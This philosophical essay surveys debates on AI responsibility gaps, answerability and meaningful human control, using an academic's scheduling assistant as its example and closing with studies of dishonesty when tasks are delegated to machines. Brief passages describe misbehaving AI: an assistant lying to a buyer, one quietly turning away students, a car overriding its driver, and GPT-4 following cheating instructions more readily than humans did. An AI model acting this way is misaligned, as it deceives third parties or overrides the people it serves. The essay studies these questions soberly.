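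In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the problem to worry about is control. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices.

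Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is largely about the word "gap", since Königs himself says that if a gap is by definition a problem, then his claim is that there aren't any.

All of this concerns blame, but Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is more flexible than the argument assumes. People hold one another to account by asking for explanations and demanding improvement, and they do these things even when the culprit can't be responsible, such as a dog that bites. Tigard concludes that technology creates no gap. Da Silva points out, however, that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there could also be several kinds of gap. Having one kind of responsibility doesn't always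 make up for lacking another, since an explanation, for instance, doesn't compensate the person who was harmed.

### Too many hands

Perhaps the gap is an old problem with a new name. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish appropriately. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contributed to the result that it is hard to say who is responsible.

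Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI's responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or a problem about collective agents, depending on what sort of agent we take an AI system to be. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, we face the problem of many hands. We could instead accept that a collective can be responsible, as many people accept that a company can.

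The philosopher Christian List has suggested that an AI system might bear responsibility in the way an organisation does. If he is right, Premise 3 is false, but that would do little for the student. A company can pay him compensation, change its policy and send someone to meet him, whereas the leader's assistant has no money, and only the leader or the provider can change how it works.

Many hands are certainly involved even when one user works alone with one assistant. Krook notes that an agent's behaviour depends on the developer's background instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the tools and other agents it deals with. Still, the two problems don't seem to be the same, since Da Silva's example involves only three people, who are hardly many hands. They sit on a committee that will cut pay only if three conditions hold. Each member thinks a different condition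 fails, so all three oppose the cut. But each condition wins a majority, so the cut goes through with nobody in favour of it.

The engineer who works alone is an even better test. Suppose that this time she is careful, and her vehicle still does something that would be inexcusable in a human driver. Only one person was involved, yet nobody seems to be to blame. So the reduction probably doesn't work, at least for blame.

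### People who can't explain themselves

Vallor and Vierkant argue against Premise 1, the claim that responsibility requires control and foresight. They call both conditions "a red herring", because human beings often fail to meet them too. In psychological experiments, hunger, tiredness, stereotypes and images shown too briefly to notice have influenced people's decisions. People also often make up reasons for their actions without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers still dispute many of these findings, but they think the evidence as a whole counts against the idea that people know why they act and have full conscious control over what they do. If lacking that knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be gaps throughout ordinary life.

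Yet people keep holding each other responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant think they are right to. They describe a doctor whose missed diagnosis leaves her patient permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she can't say why she judged the symptoms as she did. Nobody doubts that she is the one who must answer for it, even if it turns out she wasn't to blame.

To explain this, they turn to philosophers such as Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who treat responsible agency as a skill that people acquire and maintain with help from others. They write that it is more like being a competent mountain biker than like being lactose intolerant. People get better at it partly by seeing how others react to what they do. On this view, blame and resentment serve largely to make people more responsible in future. The patient's pain and anger may lead the doctor to check difficult cases with a colleague, even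 if she never discovers what went wrong in this one.

This can happen only if the reaction affects the doctor. The patient's health was at stake, but the doctor's reputation, job and confidence were too, and each of them can see what the other stands to lose. Vallor and Vierkant call this mutual vulnerability and find it missing with AI systems. Software doesn't feel shame, and although the people behind it can, there are usually so many of them, each with such a small part, that none of them has to face the person who was hurt.

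Vallor and Vierkant change the example so that the patient uploads his test results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake. The only medical professional involved has never met him. She and a team of engineers and data scientists check a sample of the system's diagnoses from time to time. It isn't clear why she should answer him rather than the person who built the model. But if she had invented, built and deployed the whole system by herself, she clearly should answer him, although she might understand the diagnosis no better. They conclude that the relationship between the parties matters most, and that knowledge and control matter less.

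This argument is persuasive about who should answer, but it doesn't show that control is irrelevant. The doctor can't explain her mistake, but she could have ordered another test. Many philosophers who make control a condition of responsibility require little more than this ordinary ability to respond to reasons. If someone had drugged her coffee that morning, the patient would want to hear from that person instead.

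The argument is rather reassuring when applied to a personal assistant. The student knows the leader and will see her again next week. Unlike the assistant, the leader can be embarrassed by what he tells her and has something to lose if he is angry. In that respect she is much more like the doctor who built her own system than like the professional who checks samples.

Vallor and Vierkant do worry that automation will weaken such feelings. Someone who uses an image generator knows what he asked for and chooses which picture to use. He would be embarrassed to be caught copying another artist by hand, but may be unmoved by a complaint that the generator copied one for him. Vallor and Vierkant base this worry on conversations they have seen online, which is weak evidence, but a leader could plausibly feel the same about refusals she didn't write.

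They also describe an airline employee at a help desk. Stranded passengers are angry with her, but she didn't cancel the flight, can't see why the system cancelled it, and can do little except point them to an app. The passengers can hurt her feelings as easily as anyone's, but doing so improves nothing. A leader would be in much the same position if her university made her use an assistant with settings she couldn't change.

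Matthias now puts more weight on those who can't easily be made to care. In *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (The Irish Times, 2023), he says closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The lorry driver

Kiener also rejects Premise 1, though only for answerability and not for blame. His example of the blameless lorry driver comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it to describe "agent-regret", the special sorrow of someone who wishes that his own actions had not contributed to a tragedy. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener draws a paradox from it, made up of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. The conflict can be put like this:

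1. The driver was not at fault.
2. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she was at fault.
3. The driver is morally responsible for the child's death.

Many philosophers would reject the third claim. Kiener sums up their reasons in *Internal Research WiP*, an announcement of a talk. The driver couldn't have foreseen the accident or prevented it when it happened, and he did nothing else wrong. But it would be appalling for him to tell the child's parents that the accident was bad luck and has nothing to do with him, and it is hard to explain why if he has no more responsibility than anyone else on the road.

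Kiener rejects the second claim instead, arguing that the driver is strictly answerable to the parents, much as the dog's owner was to the postman. The driver caused a death, and on Kiener's view anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against causing one.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to do something and don't do it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, even if I was justified in not acting on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, failing that, make it up to them or at least apologise. Kiener has to stretch the idea to fit the driver, who did everything a careful driver would do. But the driver's precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and a child is dead. The next best thing now is to face the parents, tell them what happened and what care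 he took, and assure them that he never took their child's life lightly. If he walks away, he harms them further by showing disrespect.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. The parents have a claim on the driver in particular. A critic might say that he should speak to them out of ordinary decency, since they are grieving and he can help. But a witness, who might be able to help them more, could go home once he had told them what he saw. Kiener thinks the parents would have their claim on the driver even if they already knew every fact about the accident, because they might still need to hear it from him.

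Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgment, denies that the driver is answerable. He thinks a harm reflects a person's judgment if the person still endorses his reason for acting, or if it makes sense for him to look back at how he decided and change something. The driver had no reason for hitting a child and has nothing to change. Another way to put the objection is that when we ask someone for his reasons, we assume he had an opportunity to respond to reasons, and the driver had no such opportunity once the child was in front of the lorry.

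The reply is that the driver had his opportunity earlier. He could have checked his brakes, slowed down near the school, or left the lorry at home that day, and he had reasons for each of those decisions. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply this to users of AI agents, who they say are answerable because of their "prior opportunity for precaution", whether or not they were at fault. Although the leader never had a chance to consider the student's request, she had plenty of opportunity to think about students when she set the assistant up.

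This doesn't fully meet the objection. Thousands of other drivers had the same opportunity, took the same precautions and hit nobody, and no one asks them to explain themselves. So the opportunity can't be the whole reason this driver owes an answer. He also owes one because he caused a death, which was a matter of luck. Some people will think it unfair that bad luck can leave one careful driver with a duty the others don't have. This is easier to accept when the duty is only to answer, since that is much less of a burden than deserving blame.

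In any case, holding users answerable seldom requires the strict version. Unlike the driver, the leader usually has something to change. She can look back at her instructions and add a line about thesis students, so she would probably be answerable by Shoemaker's own test. Strict answerability matters for the rare user who did everything right and would set up her assistant the same way again.

### More responsibility than anyone can use

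If fault isn't necessary, many people can be answerable for the same harm. Kiener gives the example of a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and we can suppose neither Carol nor Dan was careless.

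The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much they contributed to causing it. That might suggest that with enough contributors, each person's share becomes too small to matter. Kiener replies that partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. If two assassins shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill him, each assassin partly caused the whole death, and neither caused half of it. Kiener agrees with Michael Zimmerman that responsibility isn't like a pie, which has to be cut into smaller slices when more people share it.

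In any case, a person either owes an answer or doesn't, so answerability can't be divided into shares. How much she contributed may affect how strong her duty to answer is and whom it makes sense to ask first, but someone who contributed nothing doesn't owe an answer. Suppose Dan's settings made the car speed up and crash, and Carol had designed a backup system that would have failed in the same way but was never used. Dan owes an answer for the crash and Carol doesn't.

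But Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash in the fog, and both had obligations to guard against crashes. So did many others, such as the people who tested the car, designed its warnings or set the safety rules. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Similarly, in the case of the refusal, people at the company that provides the assistant may also owe the student an answer, but the leader still owes one.

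When many people contribute to a harm, nobody can call on all of them to answer for it, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. The student has less trouble with this than a crash victim would. He knows one of the people who owe him an answer, she has duties to him as his supervisor, and her office is down the corridor, so it isn't arbitrary to start with her. But it would be unfair to question only her because users are easier to find than engineers.

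### Making oneself answerable

In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) proposes a different way to deal with gaps. He assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create them, and asks whether a person could close one simply by declaring herself responsible. Some declarations do change what people owe each other. For example, if I tell a neighbour he may borrow my ladder, he no longer wrongs me by taking it.

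Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had already suggested that a military commander can and must accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause. Kiener rejects this and argues that a person can instead take on answerability, either before or after the harm happens.

This is the more believable proposal. Blame is supposed to fit what a person did, and saying she accepts it doesn't change what she did. But she can commit to explaining herself, much as she can make a promise. The leader might tell her group at the start of term, "If my assistant turns you down, come and ask me why," or she might first say it when the student stops her in the corridor.

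Kiener acknowledged in 2024 that the strongest objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. By then he could reply that the responsibility already existed. Someone who contributed to a harm she had a duty to guard against is already strictly answerable, along with many others. If she steps forward, people can question her without having singled her out unjustly. On this view, a declaration helps when too many people are answerable, because it settles whom to ask.

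Declaring oneself responsible isn't always enough, however. Vallor and Vierkant complain that Kiener's proposal doesn't fully explain why it matters who ends up responsible. Suppose a junior administrator offers to answer for everything the leader's assistant does. He didn't set it up and doesn't know what the leader cares about, so at best he could give the student an explanation, not the reasons the student is asking for. Kiener meant the proposal for people who are suitably placed, so it doesn't cover the administrator.

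A provider could also put a box on its sign-up page in which users accept responsibility for whatever the assistant does, and nearly everyone would tick it. If accepting responsibility works like consent, ticking the box should count only when the user does it freely and knows roughly what she is taking on. Even then, the provider is as answerable as before, because her being answerable doesn't make anyone else less so.

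### Whether an apology is enough

An answer as short as the lorry driver's suggests that strict answerability may require too little of users. A user who never has to give more than a few polite sentences may not mind having to give them often.

Kiener argues that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why they would still need blame, except where the answers show that someone was at fault. Whether he is right depends partly on what injured people want.

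Some of them want an answer. The parents may need to hear the driver himself say that he was careful and that he is sorry, and nothing else will do. But the student mainly wanted half an hour to discuss his chapter, so an apology alone would be a poor substitute while the leader still has free afternoons. Gardner's idea helps here, since the next best thing to a meeting this week is usually a meeting next week. If the refusal made the student miss something that a later meeting can't restore, such as a submission deadline, she may have to ask the faculty for an extension. She may owe him this without being to blame, and Königs likewise thinks it may sometimes be just to make people pay for harm even if they weren't to blame.

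Other people want somebody to deserve their anger. Danaher has called the lack of such a person a "retribution gap", and strict answerability doesn't fill it. If the driver took every care, the parents have no culprit to blame, however much they want one. That is sad, but it was true of accidents long before AI. The theory would be too lenient only if it excused people who were at fault, and it doesn't, because a person who has to explain what care she took may well reveal that she took very little.

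Vallor and Vierkant think apologies can fall short for a different reason. An employee of a heavily automated organisation may sincerely say that everyone there is sorry and aims to do better. But if she has no power to change anything, the victim has no reason to expect the next person to fare better. The leader does have that power, provided she can change her assistant's instructions. And if the assistant turns away another student the week after she has answered the first, she can no longer say that she had no reason to expect it.

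## Meaningful human control of an assistant

To keep her assistant from turning away the next student, the leader needs some control over how it treats students, which an off switch doesn't give her. Much of the work on what control people need over such systems uses the term "meaningful human control", which comes from debates about weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most parties to the debate like the idea, but they have never agreed on a definition.

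Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give an account of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person's presence isn't enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack, but he doesn't know enough to do anything else. They also think a person can control a system from far away and long before it acts, which makes their account promising for assistants, whose users are usually busy with something else.

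Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's view that a person controls what she does if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend this view to processes that include machines, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, that a system must both meet to be under meaningful human control.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. Good results aren't enough to meet the condition. In one well-known example, a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from huskies perfectly relied only on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

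An assistant can go wrong in the same way. The leader tells it to decline meetings until her grant application is in, and it declines ten. Then the funder emails to say it has postponed the deadline by a month. If the assistant starts accepting meetings again, it was probably tracking the deadline. If it keeps declining them, it was following something that coincided with the deadline, such as the date she first mentioned. Its behaviour should also change if she changes her mind while the facts stay the same, for example by deciding that thesis students matter more than the application.

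No assistant will respond correctly to every possible change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must set a reasonable threshold for responsiveness, which depends on the setting. They think a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. By the same reasoning, an assistant should be more responsive when it turns down students than when it sorts newsletters.

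The reasons an assistant tracks can belong to the user, designers, lawmakers or anyone else involved, so an assistant that refuses to write a threatening letter may be tracking its provider's reasons.

### Tracing

To meet the tracing condition, a system needs at least one person, among those who design or use it, who satisfies both of these clauses:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
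- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably react to her, for example with blame, because of those effects.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver can't control his car properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that one person has to satisfy both clauses. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails even though nobody means any harm. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, find the same division in partly automated cars. The manufacturer knows what the car can't do and uses its terms and conditions to make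 the driver responsible for accidents. The driver knows she is responsible but overestimates the car.

A typical user of an assistant is in much the same position as this driver. She knows that people will complain to her about what her assistant sends, so she satisfies the second clause, but she often fails the first. She has probably never seen a list of the mistakes the assistant tends to make, and she may not know that a stranger's email can change what it does. The provider's engineers know more about this, but they don't expect an angry student to complain to them. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in a "moral crumple zone", where they have no meaningful control over the outcome and serve only to absorb liability.

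However, the first clause requires only that she be in a position to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should check before take-off that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check, an accident may trace back to him. But he has to rely on engineers and mechanics for much of the check, and if they failed him, the accident may trace back to them. Designers must make it reasonably easy for him to check.

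The leader could test her assistant herself by sending it a few requests from invented students. In ten minutes she would learn that it turns students away when her diary is full, but not how it handles a message written to trick it. So a typical user can usually satisfy the first clause for ordinary mistakes but fails it for rare or technical ones.

It isn't enough for the leader to know that the assistant is unpredictable, because she doesn't know the odds of each outcome. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin does know the odds, and can't blame the coin. If the leader fails the tracing condition, that counts against blaming her. She may still owe the student an answer, since strict answerability doesn't require her to have understood the system.

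### Close and remote reasons

A person usually has many reasons for the same action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a driver who steers right to leave the motorway because she wants to go home, get an early night and do her job well the next day. They arrange such reasons by how close they are to the action. The intention to steer right is close because it is simple and comes just before the car turns. Plans and values are more remote because they cover longer periods and explain many smaller actions at once. Baum and colleagues also count the commitments that come with a person's role as remote.

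A system can respond very well to close reasons and badly to remote ones. In 2016, a man died in a Tesla on "autopilot" when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the car was responsive to his close intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car couldn't act on that. It didn't detect the lorry. It also didn't register that he was unable to step in, and if it had, it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

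They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. This seems right, since a car that can detect when its driver has stopped paying attention is more automated and also does more of what the driver wants. The conclusion is surprising if one measures control by how often the user intervenes, as designers do when they rely on approval prompts.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules for such a car. It should act on a close reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more remote one, and it should act on the closest reason that passes this test. They imagine Lucy, who insists on driving herself home in thick fog and can't see a wreck in her lane. The car takes over and steers around it, because she wants to get home safely more than she wants to drive straight ahead.

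Lucy would be grateful, but these rules would work less well for email. Suppose the leader is committed to being available to her students, but one afternoon she has a migraine and tells her assistant to turn everyone away. An assistant that always put the remote reason first would overrule her, even though people often make sensible exceptions to their own plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an example and accept that other rules might give more weight to the user's freedom.

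### A week of declined meetings

Baum and colleagues use the secretary agent to show how an assistant can fail to track remote reasons without making any obvious mistake. Over a week, it declines several meetings because the slot is taken, the leader doesn't know the person, or the topic is minor. Each reason is decent, but students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so most of the refusals go to students. If thirty people ask for a meeting and ten of them are students, for example, the assistant might decline twelve requests, nine of them from students. The leader would be dismayed, because she regards supervision as one of the most important parts of her job.

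The assistant fails the counterfactual test, because it would have declined the same nine students if she had cared nothing about supervision. It was tracking her diary, and her commitment to her students made no difference. She wouldn't have discovered this by checking the refusals one at a time, because each would have seemed reasonable to her. The same thing can happen with confidential work. The assistant forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to see it, and after half a dozen such favours the manuscript has reached many more people than she would have allowed.

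Busy people also do this without an assistant. A professor who keeps her own diary can easily fill it with journalists and leave her students whatever time is left. But she would have to read all nine messages, and by the fifth she might start to feel uncomfortable. When the assistant reads them, nobody feels that discomfort. Software can count refusals by type of sender more reliably than she can, though only if someone tells it to count students. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write her remote reasons into the normative agenda.

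She might also see the figures and not be bothered. Then perhaps the assistant was tracking her reasons quite well, and supervision mattered less to her than she thought. The students could fairly reply that how much she cares makes no difference, because she is their supervisor.

### Whose reasons they are

The students' reply depends on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that earlier work on tracking overlooked this distinction. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, if Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

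Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. The account is appealing because it draws on theories of personal responsibility, which are about normative reasons. For example, a drug addict's behaviour responds well to his craving, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop.

This creates a difficulty about whose reasons the system is tracking. Suppose a man visits his mother because she is his mother. That reason is his, and strangers don't share it. But if he visits her only because the visit will produce some happiness, then anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Philosophers call reasons of this shared kind agent-neutral, and classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are like this. Veluwenkamp's argument goes roughly as follows:

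1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are supposed to be the ones in control of it.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no reasons belong to one person more than to another, so tracking can't play that part.
4. So the account conflicts with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

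Suppose the only reason to meet the student is that the meeting would improve his thesis. Then the provider's engineers have this reason as much as the leader does. If the assistant books the meeting, it is responding to a good reason, but that doesn't show that the leader is the one in control.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Defenders of the account can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting some popular moral theories. They can let systems track motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but then they can't appeal to theories of personal responsibility for support. Or they can use tracing alone to settle who is responsible, which he thinks is the most plausible choice. Responsibility would then depend on the tracing condition, which users of assistants often fail to meet.

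Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role can make a reason hers. The leader supervises these students, so she has a reason to meet them that the provider's engineers lack. The deeper reason may be neutral, for instance that research goes better when supervisors look after their students, but her job still makes it a reason for her in particular. A utilitarian might object that her job only makes her the person best placed to act on a reason that everyone has. But to decide whom to ask, the student mostly needs to know who is best placed to act.

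Baum and colleagues admit that their reply covers only people with suitable roles, and many users have no role that bears on what their assistants do. For example, a retired man's assistant might try to raise the price of his old bicycle by falsely telling a buyer that someone else has offered more. One could say the man has the role of a seller, but that adds very little, since people shouldn't lie to each other whether or not they are selling anything.

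A private user may still have his own reason not to lie. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism think that each person has a reason not to lie *himself*, which is different from a reason to reduce the amount of lying in the world. Promises and friendships also give people reasons of their own. So private users have plenty of such reasons, and the reply that appeals to roles is narrower than it needs to be, though none of this will persuade a utilitarian.

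Sometimes the only relevant reasons are neutral. The man asks his assistant to give a hundred pounds to whichever charity will do the most good with it. The reasons for choosing one charity over another are the same for everybody, yet the gift is his because he asked for it and paid for it. Some engineers rely on this kind of link. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their users, describes systems that record whose authority each action rested on. Such a record can connect the gift to the man without anyone settling whose reasons the assistant tracked. It doesn't show that he understood what he was authorising, which is a matter for tracing. Veluwenkamp is therefore probably right that tracking shouldn't decide who is responsible. Tracking is more useful for judging whether an assistant is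 doing what it should.

### Control gaps

Some philosophers would rather talk about control than about responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists if blame is fitting for something a machine did but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that blame can't be both fitting and impossible, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do what is impossible.

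This argument is too quick, because a bankrupt person seems to have a reason to repay her friends even when she can't. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can also avoid the word "fitting" and say, as Himmelreich does, that a person who had done the same thing would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a better argument when they reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks there is a gap when a young child does damage. The comparison also fits their view that the blame often belongs to someone earlier in the chain of events, since people would blame a leader who let a five-year-old answer her mail.

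They think we should worry about control gaps instead. A system has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or ought to imitate if it isn't capable of moral control. They measure the shortfall by the risk to other people. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he starts the engine, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes doesn't have one, because the risk she posed was acceptable.

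One advantage of this idea is that it applies before anything goes wrong. The leader's assistant already had a weakness on Monday morning, before it had declined anyone, because it gave no weight to supervision. Whether this weakness is a control gap depends on how much risk is acceptable. A postponed chat about a chapter matters much less than a drunk driver, but losing supervision for a whole term could ruin a thesis.

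Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the duty to close control gaps in machines falls on "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They distinguish enablers from operators, who may have an excuse if someone else left the gap. A user of an assistant is partly an operator and partly an enabler. The leader operates the assistant, but she also writes the instructions that shape how it treats students, so it seems fair to give her part of the duty.

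They list four ways to close a gap. People could turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, add technical safety barriers, or restrict where and how it may operate. Barriers and restrictions take the least effort from the leader. She could block the assistant from declining anyone on a list of her students, or the university could ban assistants from handling supervision requests. Neither measure requires the assistant to understand why supervision matters.

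Closing the gap protects future students but does little for the one she has already turned away. That student has lost a term of supervision and may take little comfort in hearing that the risk was acceptable. Veluwenkamp still considers blame in his 2025 article *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*. He proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, one for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and one for cases where control is in the wrong place. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* focuses on how victims can make sense of what happened to them, and gives attitudes such as resentment an important role.

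### When the user's reasons are bad

An assistant can also track its user's reasons perfectly when those reasons are bad. Suppose a student has complained about the leader to the faculty, and the leader tells her assistant to keep the student away with a different polite excuse each time. The assistant does this flawlessly, and it would stop if she forgave him.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that this assistant is under meaningful human control. They discuss a commander who uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that the weapon can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she understands what it will do, so she is in control and therefore culpable. On their view, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

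If systems have to track normative reasons, however, the assistant seems to be outside meaningful human control. The student still needs supervision despite his complaint, and the assistant ignores that need. It would be absurd if this excused the leader, because then users with worse motives would have better excuses. Veluwenkamp can avoid that result by letting tracing determine who is responsible. The leader knows exactly what the assistant is doing and how the student would react if he found out.

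But the leader does have control, and she is misusing it. Fischer and Ravizza require only that people be capable of acting on good reasons, even if they don't. The process that produces these refusals includes the leader, who could recognise that she is being spiteful. If she did, she would change her instructions and the assistant would book the meeting. Together, she and the assistant are as capable of responding to good reasons as any spiteful person is.

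A designer could try to prevent this by building assistants that follow better reasons than their users do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a similar case. John is on his way home when his car reaches the wreck that Lucy's car avoided. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to drive on. The car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't necessarily recommend such cars. John's car is under human control in a sense, since it follows a legal duty to rescue that other people laid down, but John doesn't control it.

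An assistant like John's car would book the student in against the leader's orders. He would get his half hour with a supervisor who had tried to avoid him and still wanted to. The assistant might do better to refuse to invent excuses and leave her to write to him herself. She could still turn him away, but she would have to think of a reason to give him.

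## How delegation to AI changes honesty and the sense of responsibility

The leader who wanted to avoid her student had to tell her assistant to make up excuses, so she knew what she was asking for. She might have been more comfortable telling it to "keep my week free of difficult people" and letting the software decide how. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act less honestly when a machine lets them be vague about what they want.

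### Dice and dials

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results, and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60. The stakes were tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts dishonest acts such as fare dodging on public transport.

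In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 participants either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report them.

| Arrangement | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Wrote down which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
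| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, partly inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Those who used it were about as honest as their counterparts in the first study. So people don't seem to have chosen the program to make cheating easier to excuse, though many cheated once they had it.

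The 15% figure needs some care because only one end of the dial counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as a cheat six times out of seven. But people didn't set it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, whereas one in six would have done so by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

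Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's wish to see themselves as honest, which keeps many of them from lying for profit. Vaguer requests threaten that self-image less. A participant who has to write "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid noticing that she is ordering a lie. With the dial, she only indicates that she would like more profit, and the program works out which numbers to change.

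Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Köbis and colleagues hadn't predicted this. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to look at a two and type in a six, over and over. They also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The idea that a vague request feels less bad is therefore based on people's behavior rather than their reported feelings.

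Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tried removing the vagueness in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. They gave 788 people the dial and showed half of them a table of what the program would report at each setting. Those participants looked at seven or eight settings on average before choosing. The table made them better at predicting their winnings, but not more honest. When the ends of the dial were relabeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the most common choice moved from the most dishonest setting to the most honest one, though about a fifth of participants still chose "maximize cheating".

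People seem to find the dial tempting even when they know what the machine will do. Participants who knew that turning it to profit meant lying about dice still did so more readily when the setting was described as profit than when it was described as lying. A more innocent explanation is that they may have taken a setting marked "maximize profit" as permission, since the researchers had offered it to them, and they did rate high settings as more acceptable under that label. On either explanation, an assistant with a setting called "protect my time" will probably turn away more students than one with a setting called "refuse people who need me".

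### Asking in plain words

Most users write to an assistant much as they would to a colleague, rather than setting dials. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions for the dice task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as when people wrote explicit rules. People did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human. The researchers then replaced the dice with a tax return, where 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross. In this task, people wanted the machine to be slightly less honest than a human agent. On average, they meant the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%.

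The agents differed much more. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the dice instructions and paid them extra for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42% of them complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

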